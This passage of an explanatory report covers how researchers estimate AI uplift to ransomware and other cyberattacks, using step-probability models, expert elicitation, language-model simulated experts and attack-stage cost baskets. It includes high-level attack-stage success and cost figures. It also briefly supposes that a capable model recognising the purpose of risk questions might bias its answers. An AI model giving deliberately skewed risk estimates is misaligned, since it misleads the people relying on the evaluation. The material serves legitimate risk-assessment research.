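| Execution (running malicious code) | 20–90% | 50% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's control) | 25–90% | 70% | 21% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70–95% | 85% | 17.9% |
| Lateral movement | 50–80% | 65% | 11.6% |
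| Collection (gathering data to steal) | 75–95% | 90% | 10.4% |
| Command and control (sending orders to the malware) | 80–100% | 90% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration (copying the data out) | 70–90% | 85% | 8.0% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 60–90% | 80% | 6.4% |

In one line, the probability of success is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

The lowest factors limit the result most. If execution always succeeded, the result would double to 12.8%, whereas perfect command and control would raise it only to 7.1%.

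The team estimated all nine values from indirect statistics rather than measured success rates, because criminals don't publish their failures and companies report only the attacks they notice. It found no figures for how often attempts to exploit a known flaw succeed, and chose 60% partly because gangs will pick the flaws that are easiest to exploit. For privilege escalation, it cited a survey in which only 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. For encryption, it relied on reports that more than half of backups fail when companies try to restore them. These statistics suggest whether a step is easy or hard, but someone else could reasonably choose 50% or 80% instead of 70% from the same evidence.

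The first three steps are the least certain. If all three had their 5th-percentile values and the other six did not change, the probability of success would be 0.4%. If those three had their 95th-percentile values instead, it would be 22%.

The team also estimated that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, but it did not multiply this rate into the probability of success. An attack counts as a success once the gang has stolen and encrypted the data, because the victim then has to rebuild its systems whether or not it pays. Including the payment rate as a tenth step would reduce the probability to 1.9% and leave out the recovery costs of victims that refused to pay. The team used the payment rate later, in calculating the average ransom.

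### From 6.4% to $102 million a year

The other three factors needed calculations of their own. To count the gangs, the team began with an estimate of 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who rent ransomware. It assumed that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people, that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those enter through software flaws:

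200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 9.3, rounded to 10 gangs

This estimate also multiplies a chain of shares, and the 40% for double extortion looks doubtful. The team chose the source for that figure because its number was the easiest to use. Other sources the team cites found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Replacing 40% with 90% would raise the number of gangs to 21 and double the final damage estimate.

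For the number of attempts, the team made three estimates and settled on a value between them:

- Working time allows about 150 a year. An average attempt takes roughly five person-days, and six of the gang's ten members work on attacks, which would permit six attempts a week. The team halved this because small groups are rarely so efficient.
- Records of past attacks suggest about 350, if each member succeeds three or four times a year and 10% of attempts succeed.
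- A gang that needs one paid ransom a month would have to make 400, if 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay.

The team chose 200, giving most weight to working time. The last two estimates use a success rate of 10%, although the model's own rate is 6.4%. At 6.4%, these estimates would rise to about 550 and 625.

The estimate from past attacks also uses "affiliate" inconsistently. The records show roughly three to six successes a year per affiliate. When the team estimated successes per gang, it treated an affiliate as one person, so a gang of ten would succeed about 35 times a year. When it counted gangs, it treated an affiliate as a whole group, which would mean a gang succeeds only three to six times a year. The model's 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give about 13 successes, which is between the two estimates. Ten gangs would cause about $24 million of damage a year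 with three successes each, or $285 million with 35 each.

The damage from one successful attack has two parts. Recovery, which includes lost business and staff time as well as new equipment, costs about $650,000, according to a survey by the security company Sophos. The average ransom among companies that pay is about $550,000, and since only 30% pay, the average over all victims is $165,000. The sum is $815,000, which the team rounds to $0.8 million. The yearly total is then

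10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

Recovery accounts for four-fifths of the damage per attack, so an AI that only helped gangs negotiate larger ransoms would add fairly little to the total.

As a check, the team calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If the roughly 3,000 people it believes work as affiliates each earned that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. This agreement gives some support to the product of the factors but is weak evidence for each one, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same income.

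### What happens when the gang has AI

The team reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two as risk indicators. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and ranks them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people found and reported for a reward. The team used its hardest version, in which the AI has to find the flaw. They chose these two benchmarks partly because AI systems were still far from solving every task, so the model could cover abilities that no system yet had.

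The model uses one benchmark for each factor. It uses BountyBench for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the first three steps after reconnaissance and preparation, and Cybench for lateral movement, encryption, the payment rate and the costs. The team acknowledges that some of these pairings are weak. Neither benchmark fits lateral movement well, and the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either.

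The team also had to convert a benchmark score into a position on a scale of difficulty. The best system with published BountyBench results, from OpenAI, had found 5 of the 47 flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. The system had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. An expert who pictures an AI that can do everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder is therefore picturing a system unlike the one tested.

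The team estimated each factor for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that "saturates" both benchmarks, meaning it can solve the hardest tasks the team selected. In both cases, the team assumed that gangs have unrestricted use of the AI and that companies don't improve their defences. For each factor, the AI columns below give the mode, or most likely value, that the team published for its simulated experts. The probabilities of success and yearly totals in those columns come from multiplying these modes, as in the baseline, and are not SaferAI's results.

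| Factor | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Discovery | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Command and control | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
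| Impact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| **Probability of success** | **6.4%** | **11.0%** | **14.1%** |
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| **Yearly total** | **$102 million** | **$258 million** | **$590 million** |

With the AI of late 2025, small gains in seven of the nine steps raise the attack's probability of success by about 70%. The largest gain is in execution, from 0.50 to 0.61.

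Some of the differences have nothing to do with AI. To save effort, the team did not ask for new estimates of steps whose baseline was at least 85%, which were discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. The values for these steps still shift slightly between the columns because the published modes come from curves that the team fitted to the baseline ranges. With those four steps fixed at their baseline values, the probabilities of success would be 10.4% and 13.2%. The small fall in execution between the last two columns is an error. The simulated experts sometimes gave the more capable AI a lower value, although by definition it can do everything the weaker one can.

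### Why the product of the modes is not the average

The 11.0% in the table comes from setting every step to its most likely value. It is neither the most likely outcome nor the average.

Suppose an attack has three steps. Each step independently has a 60% chance of being easy, with a success rate of 0.7, and a 40% chance of being hard, with a success rate of 0.3. The mode for each step is 0.7, and the product of the three modes is 0.34. But all three steps are easy only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The most likely case is two easy steps and one hard one, for which the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.15. The mean for each step is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the mean of the product is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.16, which is less than half the product of the modes.

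Several steps in the ransomware model have the same lopsided distribution. Privilege escalation has a mode of 70% but a range from 25% to 90%, so its mean is lower than its mode. Lateral movement has a lower mode, 65%, and a much narrower range, from 50% to 80%. SaferAI ranks privilege escalation as the harder step in its bottleneck analysis, probably because of the long lower tail, although the modes alone would make lateral movement harder at baseline.

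The number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage are lopsided in the opposite direction. For such quantities the team uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × mode + highest value) / 6

If the number of gangs ranged from 1 to 40 with a mode of 10, its mean would be 13.5. The team's 1 and 40 are the 5th and 95th percentiles rather than the extremes, so the true mean is probably a little higher. Multiplying modes therefore tends to overstate the chance of success and understate the number of gangs and the damage they do, and these errors may not cancel out.

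Monte Carlo simulation avoids both errors because it draws values from the whole of each range. In each draw, the SaferAI team took every value from the same simulated expert, which preserves any tendency of one expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. The results for 100,000 draws were:

| Simulated result | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, AI of late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
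| Probability of success, both saturated | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Yearly total, AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly total, both saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely probability of success with the AI of late 2025 is 1.6%, about a seventh of the 11.0% from multiplying modes. The most likely yearly total is $103 million, compared with the $102 million that the team calculated for the baseline. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution and the $102 million is a simple product, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. Uplift can be measured only by comparing two figures of the same kind.

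The team measures uplift by comparing the means of two simulations. The mean for the AI of late 2025 must be far above $103 million, because one draw in 20 exceeds $1.7 billion, and those draws alone contribute at least $87 million to it. Because the mean depends so heavily on a few extreme draws, it is also sensitive to how experts set the upper ends of their ranges. The human experts for this scenario gave ranges with longer upper tails than the simulated experts did. They also expected much larger increases in total risk, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

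### Results across the nine scenarios

With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the lone amateur who redirects invoices. To explain their estimates, the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. Estimated risk was higher with both benchmarks saturated than with the AI of late 2025. For sabotage of a large utility, for instance, the simulated experts wrote that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits but an AI at the saturated level probably could.

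The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts expected more attempts to attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. The two pairs of scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI helps attackers move on to larger victims. In the ransomware pair, the number of gangs attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large companies barely changed. In the sabotage pair, the number of attackers grew more for the large utility, but the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one.

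Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The team offers two explanations. The first is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would cause friction for highly skilled attackers or mislead them, though they also acknowledged that attackers this capable could probably limit the friction. The second is that several small reductions multiply into a large one, as in the espionage scenario, where the experts lowered all four main factors slightly.

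The other explanation is statistical. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, even though the team had shown them the baseline. Suppose the baseline for some factor is 10, with a range from 1 to 40, and a simulated expert who expects no effect from AI answers 10, with a range from 5 to 15. With the ends of each range as the extremes, the PERT formula gives a mean of 13.5 for the baseline and 10 for the simulated expert. If the same thing happens with three factors, the product of the means falls by 59%, although the best guesses are unchanged.

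This second explanation makes the two decreases poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The team found the same narrowing in individual factors of three scenarios where total risk rose, so the reported uplift in those scenarios may be too small. The team had not yet compared the models with records of real incidents.

### Does the saturated case describe 2026?

SaferAI based its late-2025 case on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, reports that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given on the first try, as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had. The test covered 35 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative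 about its best models.

How well models now perform on BountyBench is less clear. SaferAI's figure for late 2025 was 12.5%, which was probably too low even then because the leaderboard it came from did not yet include newer models. Models have improved a great deal since, but solving Cybench puzzles does not prove that a model can find the hardest of BountyBench's real flaws.

BountyBench also affects this model's results more than Cybench does. If the factors tied to Cybench take their saturated values and the rest keep their late-2025 values, the product of the modes rises only from 11.0% to 11.3%, and the yearly total from $258 million to about $277 million. Most of the increase to the saturated case's 14.1% and $590 million depends on BountyBench. The human experts' estimates were also much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench. In 2026, the saturated case therefore describes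 only Cybench, the less influential of the model's two inputs.

Saturated benchmarks also prevent the model from distinguishing between strong AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, although the version of Mythos Preview released to selected partners was much better at developing exploits. A risk model that relied on such benchmarks would give both systems nearly the same estimate. The model's highest capability setting covers every system at or above that level, so its damage estimate may be too low for systems well above it.

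In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the SaferAI models as relying mainly on Cybench and BountyBench. The SaferAI researchers think this reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They are working on adding other indicators, including tests in simulated networks and records of real incidents.

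## Getting conditional probabilities from experts

No crime statistics show how often ransom gangs succeed with an AI system of a given ability. Jackson and colleagues point out that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. Nobody can collect statistics on systems that don't exist yet, either. SaferAI therefore obtained its models' values for AI-assisted attacks by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and uncertainty ranges from specialists. Nuclear engineers have used the method on a far larger scale. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of values over several years.

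### What the experts estimate

Murray and colleagues ask each expert to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and to estimate one factor in the risk model on that basis. For example, if this is the hardest coding task the AI can solve, how likely is it that a criminal gang with full access to the AI could develop a particular type of malware? They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers show how the probability rises with capability, so an analyst can look up a value for a new AI system without consulting the experts again.

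Here, the "hardest" task an AI can solve means that the AI solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at anything harder. Murray and colleagues also encourage experts to think about what else such an AI could probably do, since a real attack will seldom include the benchmark task itself.

An expert's estimate for a step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, as well as on the AI. An expert estimating lateral movement in the ransomware model has to imagine a gang that has already mapped the victim's network. The baseline probability of this step is 65%, but the probability that an attempt gets through this step and all the earlier ones is about 12%. If an expert gave the second number by mistake, the model would count the earlier steps twice, and its probability for the whole attack would be less than a fifth of the correct value.

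### Two rounds and a four-part answer

Most elicitation of this kind descends from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts send in estimates with reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds until they converge. SaferAI used a modified version called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

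1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them.
3. Each expert privately revises the estimate.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

The experts use the discussion to share evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree by the end.

SaferAI's first trial of the method shows why the discussion is useful. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the probability that a gang would succeed at a single step, developing and deploying malware against a large company. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%. For an AI that could solve only the easiest of five tasks, one expert first answered 75%, then 30%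 after the discussion, which was close to everyone else's answer. The discussion didn't catch every mistake, and the team had to discard the answers of two other experts who turned out after the workshop to have misinterpreted the question.

In the later ransomware study, each estimate had four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose a range and then state their confidence in it should reduce this overconfidence.

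IDEA has a good record on questions whose answers later become known. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, it has helped groups accurately predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. That record only indirectly supports using IDEA here, because nobody will ever observe how often gangs succeed with a hypothetical AI whose hardest task is a particular puzzle.

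### Weighting experts by their accuracy

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. The main alternative is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which also asks experts calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

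With 20 calibration questions, the ideal counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. An overconfident expert might get 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 1 for the ideal counts and well below 0.001 for the overconfident expert.

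Experts could get a high accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method multiplies that score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. Accuracy still matters far more. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that the score for narrowness changes slowly, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges, and that those below a certain accuracy may get no weight at all.

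The resulting weights can be very unequal. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, used seven calibration questions to weight 27 teachers. One teacher received more than a fifth of the total weight, while another had an accuracy score of about four in a billion and so received almost none. With only seven questions, some of that difference could be due to luck.

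Cooke's method would be hard to apply to AI-assisted crime because the calibration questions should resemble the questions of interest. An expert might do well on calibration questions about next year's ransomware payments and the benchmark scores of an unreleased AI system, and still be poor at judging how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would help a gang. Weighting experts equally avoids this problem, but it gives someone who has misread the question as much influence as anyone else.

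SaferAI directly tested one expert, a reviewer of its baseline values. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention, but he could still have missed an honest mistake that most people in his field would make.

### From four numbers to a curve

The analyst has to turn the expert's four numbers into a probability distribution, because the simulation needs one for each factor. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 70%, the lowest and highest plausible values are 49% and 83%, and the expert is 80% confident in that range. If the analyst splits the remaining 20% equally, there is a 10% chance that the true value is below 49% and a 10% chance that it is above 83%.

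For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The relative likelihood of each value x is

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

and the analyst chooses α and β to fit the expert's answer. In this example, α = 8 and β = 4 fit almost exactly. The curve peaks at (α − 1) / (α + β − 2) = 7/10, and its mean is α / (α + β) = 8/12, or about 67%. Most answers don't fit so neatly, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and the expert has supplied a peak and two percentiles to match. The expert's confidence also matters a great deal. At 50% confidence, the same range would cover only the middle half of the curve, which would have to be much wider.

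Quantities such as the number of gangs have no natural upper limit. The PERT distribution that SaferAI uses for these is a beta curve stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If m is the most likely value, then

α = 1 + 4(m − a) / (b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m) / (b − a)

In the earlier example of 1 to 40 gangs with a mode of 10, α is about 1.9 and β about 4.1, so the curve peaks near the low end and has a long tail of higher values. If an expert is less than fully confident in their bounds, those bounds are not the true extremes. The fitting procedure therefore adjusts a and b until the share of the curve between the expert's bounds matches the expert's confidence.

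### Combining the experts

In each draw, the ransomware simulation takes every factor from one randomly chosen expert. This can give a different result from averaging the experts' estimates first. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 10% each and another gives them 50% each. Averaging first gives 30% for each step and 9% for both together. Using one expert at a time gives 1% for both together in half the draws and 25% in the other half, for an average of 13%.

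The second approach is better if the experts disagree about something that affects both steps, such as how useful AI is to criminals. It also keeps the disagreement visible, since neither expert believes the answer is near 9%.

### The human panel

For the model of ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In each of two rounds, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so an expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, led the discussion between the rounds. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, which is why SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios. Studies that do not ask about individual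 steps can recruit more people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, drew on 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 70% success rate can rise by at most 43% in relative terms, while the number of gangs could double or grow tenfold. Only the disagreement about quantities widened as the benchmark tasks became harder.

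Lorenz and Fritz analysed the panel's individual answers. They report that the experts' first-round estimates of the number of gangs at the highest level of AI ability averaged 52, and that the median after discussion was 30. The baseline was 10. Because the simulation is equally likely to select each expert, one or two who expect a very large increase can account for much of the average harm.

One expert gave an AI-assisted value that was a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was wrong. If the baseline is 10 gangs, an expert who believes there are really 2, and that AI would add one more, would answer 3. This would count in the model as a 70% fall, although the expert expects a 50% rise. Asking each expert for their own baseline as well would distinguish the two cases, but it would mean asking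 still more questions.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between width and distance varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were probably overconfident. The check doesn't show who was right, since the whole group may be far from the truth.

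### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI created its simulated experts by giving one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. For each estimate, the prompt told the model to analyse the benchmark task, propose a range, check it for over- or underconfidence, and then give a final answer with reasons. SaferAI used only one round because a second changed little in early experiments. Using simulated experts saves a lot of time and money. When Lorenz and Fritz later repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts based on GPT-5.1, two full rounds took 11 minutes and cost $11.

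For the ransomware model, SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities that were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated experts had seen the baseline values, which were high and left little room to disagree. Small differences also multiply across steps. The experts estimated five of the attack's steps, and if the simulated values were 6% lower on each, the probability of the whole attack would be 27% lower.

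Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for why the simulated experts sometimes gave less uplift for a task ranked harder than for one ranked easier. The language model may have been influenced by how relevant each task looked to the attack step, or its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking. The human experts' answers rose more steadily, but the experts saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to give increasing numbers.

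Before using a language model to simulate experts, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI ran four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise in their methodology paper. The model's estimates tracked how long human teams had needed for Cybench tasks. They generally rose with task difficulty, and they moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger. In the fourth test, the estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the estimates are coherent and point in plausible directions, but that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. They also warn of circularity, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system that poses it. A more capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give biased answers.

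To test accuracy on something measurable, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked simulated experts to predict it from the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. Their ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test is similar to Cooke's calibration questions and has the same weakness, because predicting a benchmark score doesn't require knowing how a gang would use the AI.

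On the ransomware questions, the two language models gave very different estimates of quantities. The table shows the medians after the second round for an AI at the highest level. The last row is the product of the first two.

| Factor | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
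| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

An analyst who chose Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would estimate 19 times as many attacks. The choice of persona, or imaginary specialist, mattered much less. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the difference between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models was still 4.4. Five personas on one language model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

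### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Lorenz and Fritz also found that the human and simulated experts had interpreted one question differently. The information sheet listed the model's payment rate of 30% and its average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, but the question about the average ransom didn't specify that it covered only those victims. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. A model that multiplied that answer by the payment rate again would reduce the average ransom to about $50,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question covered only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

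The second round made this error worse in one panel. The only Opus 4.1 persona to use the intended figure answered $575,000 in the first round. It lowered its answer to $275,000 after receiving a summary that gave the panel's average as $254,000 and mentioned one unusually high estimate. Human experts also tend to move toward the group's average, so a panel can converge on a misreading if the summary reports the numbers without the assumptions behind them.

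### From benchmark task to attack step

Even an expert who understands the question has to judge what success on a benchmark implies about a real attack. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap, and their 2025 trial shows how much experts' judgments can differ. They gave two groups of experts the same information about five Cybench tasks. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60% for the gang's chance of success. The two in the other group both said 33%. The baseline was 25%, so the first group thought this AI would more than double the gang's chance of success, while the second thought it would raise it by about a third.

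The more worried group argued that many gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The other group argued that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well. Five people are too few to show which view is more common among experts, and discussion within each group probably brought its members' estimates closer together. One member of the more worried group raised an initial estimate of 40% to 55%.

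Comparisons with simulated experts don't settle the question either, because agreement depends on which language model is compared with which experts. Quarks and colleagues found that their simulated experts agreed with the more cautious humans. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the trial, GPT-5.1's estimates were close to those of the more worried group, and Opus 4.1's were higher than either group's.

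The cautious group's argument has some support. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, writes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that solving isolated tasks and sustaining a whole intrusion demonstrate different capabilities. But the lower estimates could still be wrong, because a human gang can supply the planning that the AI lacks and use the AI only for the isolated tasks.

It is also unclear when an AI counts as able to solve a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that systems succeed more often when testers allow more computation. A well-funded gang could therefore get more from a system than its published score suggests. SaferAI's procedure, however, has an inconsistency that can overstate a system's ability. Experts assume that the AI solves the hardest task more than nine times out of ten, but the ransomware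 model records the hardest task that a system solved in a single attempt. A system that succeeds only half the time has an even chance of passing, and the model would then treat it as reliable.

The SaferAI researchers accept that the inference is uncertain, but the evidence so far supports their argument that experts can see where they disagree when they give explicit numbers. In the 2025 trial, most of the disagreement stemmed from whether puzzles resemble real attacks. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, the two language models gave very different numbers, 27 and 175, but listed the same obstacles to growth in the number of gangs, such as police action and a saturated market. Someone who read only their explanations would have thought they agreed.

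Finding a disagreement doesn't resolve it, and the researchers who ran the trial argue that adding more puzzles to benchmarks won't help. They recommend uplift studies, in which people attempt a step of an attack with and without AI. The SaferAI team hopes to record its predictions before such studies take place, so that the measured results would test what the experts inferred about an attack step from a benchmark.

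## Other ways to put AI's contribution to cyberattacks into numbers

Step models need a success probability for every step, and experts disagree about how to derive one from a benchmark score. Other researchers avoid that problem by estimating what each stage of an attack costs, asking forecasters how much total damage they expect, or calculating how much worldwide cybercrime losses would grow.

### What each stage of an attack costs

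A stage of an attack may be a serious obstacle even if attackers never fail at it, because it takes months of skilled work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's main danger in cyberattacks is that it could make such stages cheap. They propose tracking the cost of attacks the way economists track inflation. An analyst would choose a representative set of attacks, estimate the cost of each stage, and track how those costs change as AI improves.

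The Google DeepMind team chose seven types of attack for the basket, including phishing, malware and denial of service. It drew partly on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Those records show where attackers try AI but not what an attack costs, so the team asked ten Google security experts about 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010. For two attacks each, the experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to complete each stage without AI, plus any direct expenses. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

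| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided in these proportions. An AI that halves the cost of weaponization saves the attacker about $18,000, while one that makes installation free saves only $3,200. Even if weaponization cost nothing, the attacker would still spend $64,000. To halve the cost of the whole attack, AI would have to cut the cost of both weaponization and reconnaissance by about 90%.

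In the Google estimates, reconnaissance and weaponization take more than half of the resources, whereas SaferAI's ransomware model assigns a probability of 100% to reconnaissance and to resource development, its rough equivalent of weaponization. Part of the difference arises because the gang in SaferAI's model rents its malware, while the attackers in most of Google's cases had to build theirs.

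A lower cost per attempt makes more attacks worth trying. If an attempt costs $10,000 and a success brings in $200,000, an attacker breaks even when 5% of attempts succeed. At $5,000 an attempt, 2.5% is enough. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about attackers who are willing to fail repeatedly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) identifies skilled labour as the main limit on the volume of attacks so far.

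But the size of a saving doesn't determine how many attacks will follow. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes an attacker who adjusts their effort to its cost and to the defences they face, and who doesn't attack at all above a certain cost. A large saving would therefore change nothing if the cost stayed above that level, but even a small saving could lead to many attacks if it brought the cost below it.

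The cost shares are rough. The team chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so the shares may not describe ordinary crime. For six of the attacks, only one expert made the estimates. A single case can also change the averages substantially. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now far behind the best, 50 hacking puzzles to see which stages of an attack AI might make easier. It solved 11, with success rates of 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates don't measure how much effort AI would save an attacker. A 30% success rate on malware puzzles could mean saving months or almost nothing, depending on how long it takes to recognise and repair the failures.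 The researchers recommend comparing the time an AI needs with the time a person needs, which would come closer to measuring the effort saved, but they published only success rates.

### Asking directly about damage from worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

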